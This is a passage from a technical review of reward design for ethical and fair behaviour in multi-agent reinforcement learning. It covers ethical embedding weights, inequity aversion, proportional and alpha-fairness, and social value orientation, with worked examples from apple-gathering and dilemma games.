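An agent with a task to perform needs the game reward as well as the moral one, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the moral reward. If the weight is too small, the agent will ignore the moral reward, and if it is too large, the agent may neglect its task. Ethical embedding is a method for calculating this weight. Rodriguez-Soto introduced it for a single agent in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extended it to groups in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*.

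The method starts with two separate objectives. The individual objective is the game reward r_i. The ethical objective has a normative part n_i, which is zero or negative and punishes violations, and an evaluative part e_i, which is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy acts. The agent finally learns from

$$u_i = r_i + w_e\,(n_i + e_i)$$

where w_e is the ethical weight, the same for all agents.

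A policy is ethical if it gets the highest possible return on both n_i and e_i, so an agent can't make up for violations with good deeds. The best-ethical policy is the ethical policy with the highest game return, so the agent pursues its own interest only when doing so doesn't lower its return on n_i or e_i.

A large enough ethical weight, w_e, can reproduce this priority in a single sum. Suppose a rival policy earns 12 more in game reward than the best-ethical policy but 5 less in ethical reward. The best-ethical policy has the higher total once w_e exceeds 12/5, or 2.4. Each rival has such a threshold, and because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, there is a largest threshold. Any weight above it makes ethical conduct the most rewarding option.

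With several agents, the thresholds depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues handle this in four steps:

1. Fix the policies of all agents but one arbitrarily. This leaves a single-agent problem, which an ethics-first algorithm can solve. Repeat for each agent.
2. Combine the resulting policies into the target behaviour for the group.
3. Hold the others to the target behaviour and find the smallest weight at which each agent's best reply is its own part of it.
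4. Give every agent the largest of these weights.

The method assumes that each agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do, in which case the arbitrary choice in step 1 does no harm. It also assumes that a weight large enough when the others behave ethically is still large enough when they don't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where a few agents can meet the moral objective for everyone, as when one passer-by is enough to save a drowning child. Under these assumptions, they prove that behaving ethically is each agent's best policy whatever the others do.

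They tested the method on two agents who gather apples on a 4-by-3 grid. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. When both reach for the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. A donation box lets either agent give or take apples. The game reward is 1 for each apple gained, −1 for each one donated, and −1 for every step with fewer than 10. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking an apple from the box without needing it.

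A donation gives the giver an immediate reward of 0.7w_e − 1, which is positive only if w_e is above 1.43. The algorithm, which also counts later consequences, found weights of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.9 for boxes that hold 1, 5 and 15 apples. The table shows averages over 50 test runs of 400 steps each. The equality column is one minus the Gini coefficient that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report.

| Setting | Apples, less efficient agent | Apples, more efficient agent | Apples left in box | Runs where both survive | Equality |
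|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.72 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.92 |

With the ethical reward, the weaker agent survived whatever the size of the box. Equality rose with the size of the box, but partly through levelling down. With the largest box, both agents finished with fewer apples than with the smallest, while about 15 apples sat unused. Agents are rewarded for donating as long as the box has room, whether or not anybody needs the apples, and because ethics has strict priority, they keep donating at their own expense.

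Designers can instead keep the rewards separate and give the agents an algorithm that prioritizes the ethical objective. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this with the five-apple box, both agents survived, but the more efficient one finished with about five fewer apples than under embedding. When they set the same algorithm to prioritize the individual objective, the weaker agent died. They prefer embedding mainly because a designer who controls the environment may not control the agents' learning algorithms.

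### Embedding with deep learning

The exact method works through tables of states, so it can't handle larger games. Even the small gathering game has 18,432 states after simplification. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaced the exact calculations with neural networks trained by PPO. Its version of the game has a map of 16 by 32 cells and five agents, two of them efficient. Each agent sees only the 9 by 9 area around it and needs 15 apples to survive.

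The algorithm first trains the agents with a deliberately excessive weight, here 10, to obtain a reference policy that is clearly ethical. It then trains them with a weight of 0. For each agent, it finds the weight at which the two policies would be worth the same:

$$w = \frac{G_0 - G_{ref}}{H_{ref} - H_0}$$

G is the agent's game return and H is its ethical return, under the zero-weight policy (0) and the reference policy (ref). The algorithm takes the largest of these weights, adds a small margin and trains the agents again. If their ethical returns match those under the reference policy, it stops. Otherwise it repeats the calculation with the newly learned policy.

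The returns of one of the efficient agents determined the weight in this experiment. Between the zero-weight policy and the ethical reference policy, its game return fell by 39.32, from −125.33 to −164.65, and its ethical return rose by 15.61, from −0.28 to 15.33. Dividing the loss by the gain gives a weight of about 2.5. With the margin, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues used 2.6, and one further round of training was enough.

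All five agents survived in every test run with this weight, whereas at least one died in every run with a weight of 0. In 1,000 runs of 500 steps, no agent took an apple it didn't need. The moral reward also raised the collective return, the sum of the five game returns, from −1,715 to −1,142. The two efficient agents lost about 13 and 32 points compared with the selfish outcome. They had lost 39 and 45 under the excessive weight of 10, which is a good reason to look for a small weight.

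Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reached similar results with a different method in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They obtained the reference policy from an ethics-first version of PPO, then found the weight by binary search, halving the interval from 0 to 10 six times and retraining the agents each time. When two of the five agents were efficient, the weight was 2.5, and the share of runs in which everyone survived rose from 10% to 100%. When four were efficient, the weight was 1.72, and the share rose from 66% to 98%.

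Neither deep version keeps the exact method's guarantee, because PPO may fail to find the best policy, so designers have to check the trained agents. They also still have to supply the ethical reward, and embedding will enforce that reward even if it is badly chosen.

### Judging an act by several principles

The ethical reward in the gathering game lists particular acts, such as donating a surplus apple. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, derive theirs from general principles, so that nobody has to label the acts. Their method, PriENE, compares the well-being of all agents before and after each act. It applies three tests:

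- **Utilitarian:** has the total risen?
- **Maximin:** is the worst-off agent better off? This principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Egalitarian:** have the agents' distances from the average shrunk, when added together?

Each test yields a sanction, which is positive if things improved by that test's standard, negative if they got worse and zero if nothing changed. The agent averages the three sanctions into one number, F, and learns from r + F, where r is its game reward. Unlike the agents of Tennant and colleagues, it keeps the game reward. Woodgate and Ajmeri treat that reward as a fourth principle, egoism.

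They tested this in a harvest game where each agent can collect berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to one another. An episode ends after 200 steps or when every agent has died. The table compares averages over 1,000 episodes for societies in which all agents follow the same principle.

| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Berries, worst-off agent | Berries, all agents | Length of episode |
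|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined (PriENE) | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The combined society came first or second in every column. The societies that followed a single principle had clearer drawbacks. Utilitarian agents gathered more than egoists but left the worst-off agent with slightly less. Egalitarian agents helped the worst-off agent most but gathered the least overall.

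Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that the combination did better than each principle at that principle's own aim, for instance by leaving the worst-off agent with more than maximin did. However, maximin was a weak competitor. It barely improved on egoism in that respect, possibly because its sanction is zero for any act that doesn't affect the worst-off agent, so the agents seldom had anything to learn from. The combination led the egalitarian society in equality by only 0.01, and Woodgate and Ajmeri, who call the results preliminary, don't report how much the figures vary between runs.

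Using only the direction of each change avoids having to compare a gain in total welfare with a loss of equality, but it ignores the size of the changes. If all sanctions are the same size, an act that adds 10 berries to the total and slightly widens the gap between agents scores the same as one that adds one berry and greatly widens the gap.

### The objection to a single moral scale

All these agents ultimately learn from a single numerical reward. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue that such a reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to exploit its flaws. They also argue that moral theories usually share no common unit, so a reward that combines them depends on the scale chosen for each.

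The scale of the kindness reward affects how the mixed agent of Tennant and colleagues behaves. The agent switches to defecting against defectors when its weight on equality, β, reaches 0.625. If kindness had kept its original value of 5, the switch would come at β = 0.89. An agent with β = 0.75 would therefore defect against defectors on the current scale but cooperate unconditionally on the original one, even though no one had changed their view of how much kindness matters.

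Embedding avoids this problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that multiplying the normative or evaluative reward by any positive number leaves the target behaviour the same, because the algorithm adjusts the ethical weight to compensate. But the proof requires a policy that maximises both rewards at once. When two moral values conflict, no such policy exists, and someone has to decide which value comes first. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends embedding to several ranked values for one agent. In its example of a self-driving car, the behaviour depends on how the designer ranks safety, comfort and achievement (the car's individual objective), much as it depends on the reward scales without embedding.

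Ghasemi and Crowley recommend multi-objective learning, in which the agent keeps a separate return for each value. One policy is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy beats in this sense form the Pareto set, from which designers can see how much of one value they must give up to gain more of another.

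Scoring each value separately can also reveal policies that a weighted sum would never select. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. None beats another on both values, and many people would choose the balanced one. But if the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

The weakness of this reply is that an agent can carry out only one policy at a time, and Ghasemi and Crowley concede that the Pareto set does not determine which one to use. They also ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that if it can't, the limitation may lie in the standard framework.

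An experiment from the same research group suggests that the trouble comes more from adding values up than from using one number. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained single agents in Craftax, a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. One method subtracted a fixed penalty for each kill. A second, the Lagrangian method, adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average number of kills within a set limit. A third scored whole episodes and withdrew nearly all credit for any episode with more than one kill. Under this rule, an episode with a game return of 34 is worth about 33 after one kill and about −2 after two.

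A fixed penalty can't express a limit of one kill per episode, because four kills in one episode and none in the next three receive the same total penalty as one kill in each of the four. The methods performed equally well on average return and average violations, but the agents trained on whole episodes exceeded one kill in only 0.4% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the Lagrangian agents and 13.8% for agents with a fixed penalty.

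The last figure overstates the difference, because the fixed-penalty agents also killed nearly twice as often on average. The Lagrangian agents are a fairer comparison, since they had almost the same return and the same average rate of kills, and the gap between them and the agents trained on whole episodes is small. The gap was much larger in a second task that limited how much wood an agent could cut. Agents trained on whole episodes went more than one unit over the limit in 10% of episodes, and Lagrangian agents did so in 55%, though one of the training runs for this task collapsed.

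The agents that kept best to the limit still learned from a single number, a non-linear function of total game return and total violations. The agents could observe both running totals. Singh and colleagues chose the limit and the penalties by hand, so the method makes the moral judgement explicit but still depends on it. They have not yet tested the method in social dilemmas, where one agent's violations can change what the others learn.

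## Fairness terms that respond to unequal outcomes

The best-known fairness term comes from economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999 as a model of why people in laboratory games share money with strangers and pay to punish free-riders. For N players, an agent's reward becomes

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

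Dividing by N − 1 makes each penalty an average over the other agents, so the weights are comparable across groups of different sizes. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, because they mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty for being behind to envy and the penalty for being ahead to guilt.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

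The formula suits games that pay everyone at the same moment. In Clean Up, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 11. A step-by-step comparison would penalise the first agent for being ahead and then for being behind, although each has had one apple. In 2018 Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving every agent a trace, a running sum of its rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

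$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how fast old rewards fade. The two penalties compare traces instead of current rewards, and every agent can observe every trace.

Suppose γλ is 0.9. Agent A eats an apple in each of the first three steps while agent B cleans the river, and then they swap roles.

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | A's trace | B's trace | A's lead |
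|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.90 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.71 | 0 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.71 | −0.73 |

With β = 0.05, A receives a reward of 0.86 instead of 1 for its third apple. With α = 5, B receives a penalty of 13.6 at the same step. By step 6 both have eaten three apples, but B counts as ahead because it ate more recently.

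The penalty also continues after A eats an apple. Each apple adds 1 to A's lead at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10. If A stays ahead throughout, one apple adds 10β to its total penalty, or half a point at β = 0.05, so a weight that looks negligible can matter a good deal. Each apple that B eats while behind reduces A's penalty by the same half point, which gives A a reason to clean.

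### What the 2018 experiments found

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a policy-learning algorithm older than PPO. Agents without a fairness term failed to cooperate in either apple game. Results were strongest with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The two kinds of aversion succeeded in different games.

| Agents averse to | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Being ahead (β) | Large gain, with two of the five agents cleaning consistently | Small gain, with all five agents averse |
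| Being behind (α) | No gain | Large gain, even with one averse agent |

In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead fastest by cleaning, which grows apples for the others to eat. In Commons Harvest, it would have to leave the right apples uneaten, and these change from moment to moment, so the penalty for being ahead is a poor guide to which ones to leave.

Aversion to being behind works by leading agents to fine those ahead of them. At step 3 of the example, B could eliminate its penalty of 13.6 by fining A, since a fine takes one point from B and 50 from A's trace. In Commons Harvest, agents fine overharvesters as they pull ahead, and the overharvesters learn restraint. But each fine takes 51 points from the group, equal to the reward from 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. In Clean Up, fines don't make cleaning more attractive,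 so the river stays dirty.

One agent that hands out fines can discipline four others, but aversion to being ahead restrains only the agent that has it. Hughes and colleagues found that nearly the whole group had to share it, because selfish agents exploited the rest. A simplified calculation in their paper points to a second reason. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator c, and a share p of the group cooperates. A defector is then ahead of the group's average by (d − c)p, so cooperating is better only if

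$$\beta p > 1$$

When almost everybody defects, p is small and a defector is barely ahead of anyone. Aversion to being ahead can therefore sustain cooperation that already exists, but it is weak at starting it. Early learning in Clean Up happens to produce several cooperators, whereas in Commons Harvest the agents learn to overharvest first. (β has to exceed 1 here because cooperating brings others no benefit in the short run. The trace helps by multiplying the nominal weight.)

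When Hughes and colleagues delayed the added reward, it no longer helped in either game. They conclude that the term helps mainly by linking an act to its distant consequences. The damage from overharvesting appears hundreds of steps later, but the gap in reward between the agents appears immediately. If the term worked only by changing which outcomes the agents prefer, the delay should have mattered less, because the same penalties still arrive. But any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late, so the test doesn't rule out that the term also changes the agents' preferences.

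They also placed two agents in separate rooms with apples and a button. Agents averse to being ahead often pressed a button that gave their own uneaten apples to the other agent. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's uneaten apples, though this gained them nothing. These agents therefore learned the levelling down that the formula permits.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained groups of four agents with PPO and gave some agents better starting positions. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in Clean Up and did poorly in Commons Harvest. Their rewards in Commons Harvest were the most equal of the seven methods tested, with a Gini coefficient of 0.087 (0 means full equality), but most of the agents earned little. Kim and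 Sycara define the inequity term using current rewards rather than reward traces, so they may have tested a weaker version than the original.

### When agents differ in ability or opportunity

Inequity aversion treats any gap in rewards as a sign that an agent is taking too much. This is reasonable if the agents are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how it fails when agents differ, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs in years of prison. The second prisoner has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to every sentence that prisoner can receive.

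| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is behind in all four outcomes, even when it exploits the first. The gap is five years under mutual cooperation and two when the second defects against a cooperator. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, defecting is therefore worth 1 + 3α more to the second prisoner than cooperating, whatever the first does, and its incentive to defect grows with its aversion to being behind. The first prisoner is always ahead, so it cooperates unconditionally once β exceeds 1/3, and the fairness term then leads to an outcome in which the second prisoner exploits the first.

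Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each agent against its own range before comparing it with anyone else:

$$n_i = \frac{e_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i}$$

Here e_i is the agent's current trace, and m_i and M_i are the lowest and highest traces it has had so far. With the prisoners' payoffs, the formula gives each prisoner 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, while an exploiter gets 1 and its victim gets 0. Only exploiters are now penalized for being ahead, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when β is greater than 1 for both prisoners.

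The method also multiplies each agent's α and β by a factor specific to that agent, usually a larger one for agents with more influence on the game. In Commons Harvest, Demir and colleagues set this factor to 6 for agents with an advantage and 4 for the rest. Agents also compare themselves using local information, which they pass on when they meet, instead of observing every trace.

In Coins, one of the test games, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In the unequal version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5, with the penalties scaled to match. Selfish learners took every coin they could and averaged zero reward. Ordinary inequity aversion led to some cooperation. With the corrected term, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

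In Commons Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Ordinary inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. A related term, which penalises any departure from equal rewards, led low earners to target high earners and zap them out of the game for 25 steps at a time. The correction eliminated both problems. But the corrected agents differ from the originals in all three respects, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the new fairness measure and how much from the heavier weights.

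The correction introduces a moral problem of its own. It treats an agent at its ceiling of 5 apples as equal to one at its ceiling of 50. Because the range is based only on what an agent has achieved, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples has a low ceiling and will seem to be doing well with very few.

In Kim and Sycara's version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green. If both agents take only their own colour, the green agent earns 15 points for every 16 coins and the red agent earns 1. Demir and colleagues would call this full cooperation, but Kim and Sycara call it unfair and want the green agent to give up some coins. For each green coin the red agent takes, it gains 1 point and the green agent loses 3, 1 for the missed coin and 2 as a penalty. The agents earn the same, 4.5 points each, when the red agent takes 3.5 of the 15 green coins, but their total has then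 fallen from 16 to 9. Neither experiment can settle which outcome is better, because that depends on whether an agent is entitled to what its luck or ability brings it.

### Fairness over a whole episode

A designer can reach outcomes between these two extremes by maximising a welfare function that trades output against equality. Applying this function to returns over the whole episode avoids a weakness of the trace that Mohamed and colleagues point out: an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it.

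Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, made an early move in this direction. Their agents maximise

$$u_i = \Big(\sum_j w_j R_j^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

where R_j is agent j's discounted future return and w_j the weight on it. With ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and inequality doesn't matter. As ρ falls, low returns count for more, until only the lowest return matters. Wei and colleagues report that these agents achieved a higher collective return and more equality than inequity-averse agents in both apple games. The weights on others' returns led agents to contribute to the public good, and the fairness parameter led them to do so mutually.

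**Proportional fairness** is a standard engineers use in telecommunications to divide network capacity. An outcome is proportionally fair if no change to it would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. In the game with 15 green coins in 16, if the red agent is allowed to take a first green coin, the green agent loses 20% of its 15 points and the red agent gains 100%. Once the green agent has 9 points and the red agent has 3, another transfer would reduce the green agent's points by 33% and raise the red agent's by 33%, so the transfers stop. This outcome also maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns, and therefore their product, so proportional fairness is closely related to Nash welfare.

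Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, combine the logarithm with an empathic weight w:

$$u_i = \ln R_i + w\sum_{j \neq i}\ln R_j$$

They prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a two-player dilemma when

$$w \ge \frac{\ln T - \ln R}{\ln R - \ln S}$$

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating against a defector. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this gives ln(4/3)/ln 3, or about 0.26. The threshold without logarithms is 0.5.

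Cooperation is easier to sustain on this scale, but not easier to start. Against a defector, cooperating is worth w ln 4 and defecting is worth (1 + w) ln 2, so defecting is better for any w below 1. When w is between 0.26 and 1, the pair can settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, much as under inequity aversion. The 0.26 threshold also depends on where the zero point of the payoffs is set. Adding 10 to every payoff changes nothing for selfish players, but it raises the threshold to 0.44.

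In games over many steps, the agents apply the logarithm to each agent's expected return from the start of the episode. The learning algorithm divides every gain or loss by the affected agent's expected return, so an extra apple for an agent that expects a return of 5 counts four times as much as one for an agent that expects 20. Unlike inequity aversion, the logarithm can't lead to levelling down when w is positive, because raising any agent's return raises the total.

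Xu and colleagues tested the objective in Clean Up with seven agents and episodes of 100 steps. With full weight on others (w = 1), the group eventually gathered about 120 apples per episode, against about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum of rewards. Under the plain sum, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the learning signal. When an agent receives everybody's rewards, it is hard to identify which ones its own actions caused, and the agent gets credit for successes it had no part in. When they varied w, the group gathered the most apples at w = 0.7. Output was lower at w = 1 and also at w = 0.2, where too few agents coordinated on cleaning. They acknowledge that apples were plentiful in these tests, so the agents seldom had to share a scarce supply.

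**Alpha-fairness** makes the strength of the concern for equality adjustable. It replaces the logarithm with

$$U_k(x) = \frac{x^{1-k}}{1-k}$$

for any k other than 1, and with ln x for k = 1. (The parameter is usually written α, hence the name.) Applied to the game with 15 green coins in 16, the formula gives these outcomes for every 16 coins:

| k | Green coins the red agent takes | Green agent's points | Red agent's points | Total |
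|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Infinite | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

When k = 0, only the total return matters. Setting k = 1 gives proportional fairness, and as k approaches infinity the aim becomes to maximise the lowest return. Wei and colleagues' function ranks outcomes in the same way if all its weights are equal and ρ = 1 − k. No value of k is correct in itself, but a designer who picks one has at least stated how much total return they would give up for more equality.

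Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this function as the objective that all agents share. Agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the changes made before its turn. For the exact version of the algorithm, Xu and colleagues prove that the objective never falls and that the policies approach Nash equilibria. At such an equilibrium, the group might still do better if several agents changed their policies together. The proof assumes that agents see the full state and that rewards are never negative, which excludes the fines of the 2018 games.

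Their results are more modest than the earlier ones for proportional fairness in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, the fair agents gathered slightly more apples, and gathered them more equally, than agents trained with the same algorithms on the plain sum. In Clean Up, they were again more equal but barely more productive. This suggests that the threefold advantage in the earlier experiment was due in large part to how badly its algorithm learned from the plain sum. In Clean Up, the older proportional-fairness algorithm, which has no such proof, even seemed to do better than the new ones.

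Higher values of k generally produced more equality, but training became unstable when k was above 1. This happens because each agent's weight is roughly 1 divided by its expected return to the power k. If two agents have expected returns of 20 and 5, the poorer one gets 4 times the weight of the other at k = 1 and 16 times at k = 2. At high k, the group therefore learns mainly from its least successful agent, and if that agent stops improving, the others do too.

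Kim and Sycara's own method, FCGrad, changes the learning step and leaves the rewards unchanged. Each agent computes two policy updates, one to raise its own return and one to raise the group's average. If the two conflict, the agent uses the update for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. An agent therefore prioritizes its own return when it is below the average and the group's when it is above. In Clean Up, FCGrad matched the average return of agents trained on the group's reward, with a Gini coefficient of 0.22 compared with 0.56 for those agents. In the game with 15 green coins in 16, the two agents finished with nearly identical returns. Because FCGrad aims at equal returns, the objection that equality may be the wrong target when agents differ also applies to it.

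### Equal splits in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum and often reject offers below 20%.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, had pairs of Q-learners play this game repeatedly in fixed roles. Proposers offered 30%, 50% or 80% of the sum, and responders chose one of the same figures as the least they would accept. Each player kept one table of values for money and another for fairness, which paid a reward r whenever both players received the same amount. It then chose the move with the highest combined value,

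$$(1-\omega)\,Q_{money} + \omega\,Q_{fair}$$

where ω is the weight on fairness.

About 85% of offers were equal splits even with ω = 0, and this share approached 100% as ω rose past a moderate threshold. A larger fairness reward r lowered the threshold.

The high starting figure depended on what the proposer could observe. In a second version, proposers cared only about money and saw only their own previous offer, not the responder's last move. Both players settled on 30% when the responder's weight on fairness was low, and on equal splits when it was high enough. The responder's concern for fairness was sufficient to produce equal splits because the responder could reject the deal.

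When both players valued fairness and r = 0.2, responders mostly held out for half at ω = 0.2, mostly accepted 30% at ω = 0.5, and mostly held out for half again at ω = 0.8. At ω = 0.5, proposers already offered half because of their own fairness reward, so low offers came only from occasional random moves, and responders did better to take the money. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and earns the fairness reward. Over a single round, rejecting a 30% offer is worth more than accepting it when 0.2ω exceeds 0.3(1 − ω), which means ω is above 0.6.

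At ω = 1, responders were about as likely to demand 80% as to accept 30%. Proposers still offered half, so a demand for 80% left both players with nothing. This outcome earned the same fairness reward as an equal split.

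## Rewards that give weight to other agents' outcomes

Unlike some fairness terms, a positive empathic weight never favours levelling down. Papers use different scales for the weight, so a weight of 1 can mean that an agent counts its partner's reward half as much as its own, counts both equally, or ignores its own.

### One weight on several scales

The table shows how to convert between the forms for two agents. The last two columns give the value at which cooperation starts to give the agent a higher reward than defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the value at which the agent weights its own reward and the other agent's equally.

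| Form | Reward | Equivalent w | Cooperation pays above | Equal weights at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on partner | r_i + w·r_j | w | 1/2 | 1 |
| Convex mix | (1 − v)r_i + v·r_j | v/(1 − v) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Share of the total | r_i + a(r_i + r_j) | a/(1 + a) | 1 | Never |
| Mix with the average | (1 − b)r_i + b(r_i + r_j)/2 | b/(2 − b) | 2/3 | 1 |
| Angle | cos φ·r_i + sin φ·r_j | tan φ | 26.6° | 45° |

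These conversions work because multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only the ratio between the two weights matters. For example, a convex mix with v = 1/3 is ⅔r_i + ⅓r_j, and dividing it by ⅔ gives r_i + ½r_j. Apt and Schäfer prove in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) that four forms of this kind are equivalent for any number of players.

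In larger groups, how much each of the others counts also depends on whether a formula sums or averages their rewards. Formulas that use the angle usually average them, so an agent at 45° in a group of five gives each of the other four only a quarter of the weight it gives itself. It would need an angle of about 76° to weight everyone equally.

The angle comes from psychology, where social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes people who maximise their own success, the collective total, other people's benefit, or the gap between their own outcome and everyone else's. In the two-agent formula, these motives correspond to 0°, 45°, 90° and −45° respectively. Most versions in the literature are linear, as Wei and colleagues note,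 but they can still differ. For example, Mohamed and colleagues add the angle formula to the game reward instead of replacing the game reward with it, so their agents still favour themselves at 45°.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the angle as a target instead of a pair of weights. They express the ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own as an angle θ, and penalise the agent for missing its target φ:

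$$\theta = \arctan\Big(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\Big), \qquad u_i = r_i - q\,|\varphi - \theta|$$

Here q sets the size of the penalty, and the rewards are smoothed over time, much like the traces used for inequity aversion. Despite its name, this term is not an empathic weight. Demir and colleagues point out that a target of 45° creates an incentive for equality. The penalty is then zero whether everyone has ten apples or one. With a target of 90°, an agent that has earned nothing meets its target as soon as the others have a single apple, and it gains nothing more if they get a hundred.

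This may be why a target of 45° achieved so little in McKee and colleagues' experiments. They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played in each episode. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with separate patches of apples. In HarvestPatch, the average collective return was 588 for selfish populations, 666 for populations at 45° and 1,553 at 90°. In Clean Up, the figures were −10, 1 and 564. In the 90° populations, however, a few agents received most of the return.

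### How much weight a game requires

Apt and Schäfer use the share-of-the-total form to measure how strongly a game discourages cooperation. A social optimum is an outcome with the highest possible total payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest share, a, of the total payoff that must be added to each player's payoff to make a social optimum a Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 5 if only one does. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 6a and defecting is worth 4 + 5a. These are equal at a = 1, so the selfishness level is 1, which is the same threshold as w = 1/2 on a different scale. At exactly 1 the player is indifferent, so a learning agent needs a slightly higher a to prefer cooperating.

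For two-player dilemmas of this kind, the level is the defector's gain divided by the group's loss:

$$a = \frac{T - R}{2R - T - S}$$

As before, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating against a defector. If T is no greater than R, as in the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the level is zero. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the level, although it does change the threshold for agents that take logarithms of returns.

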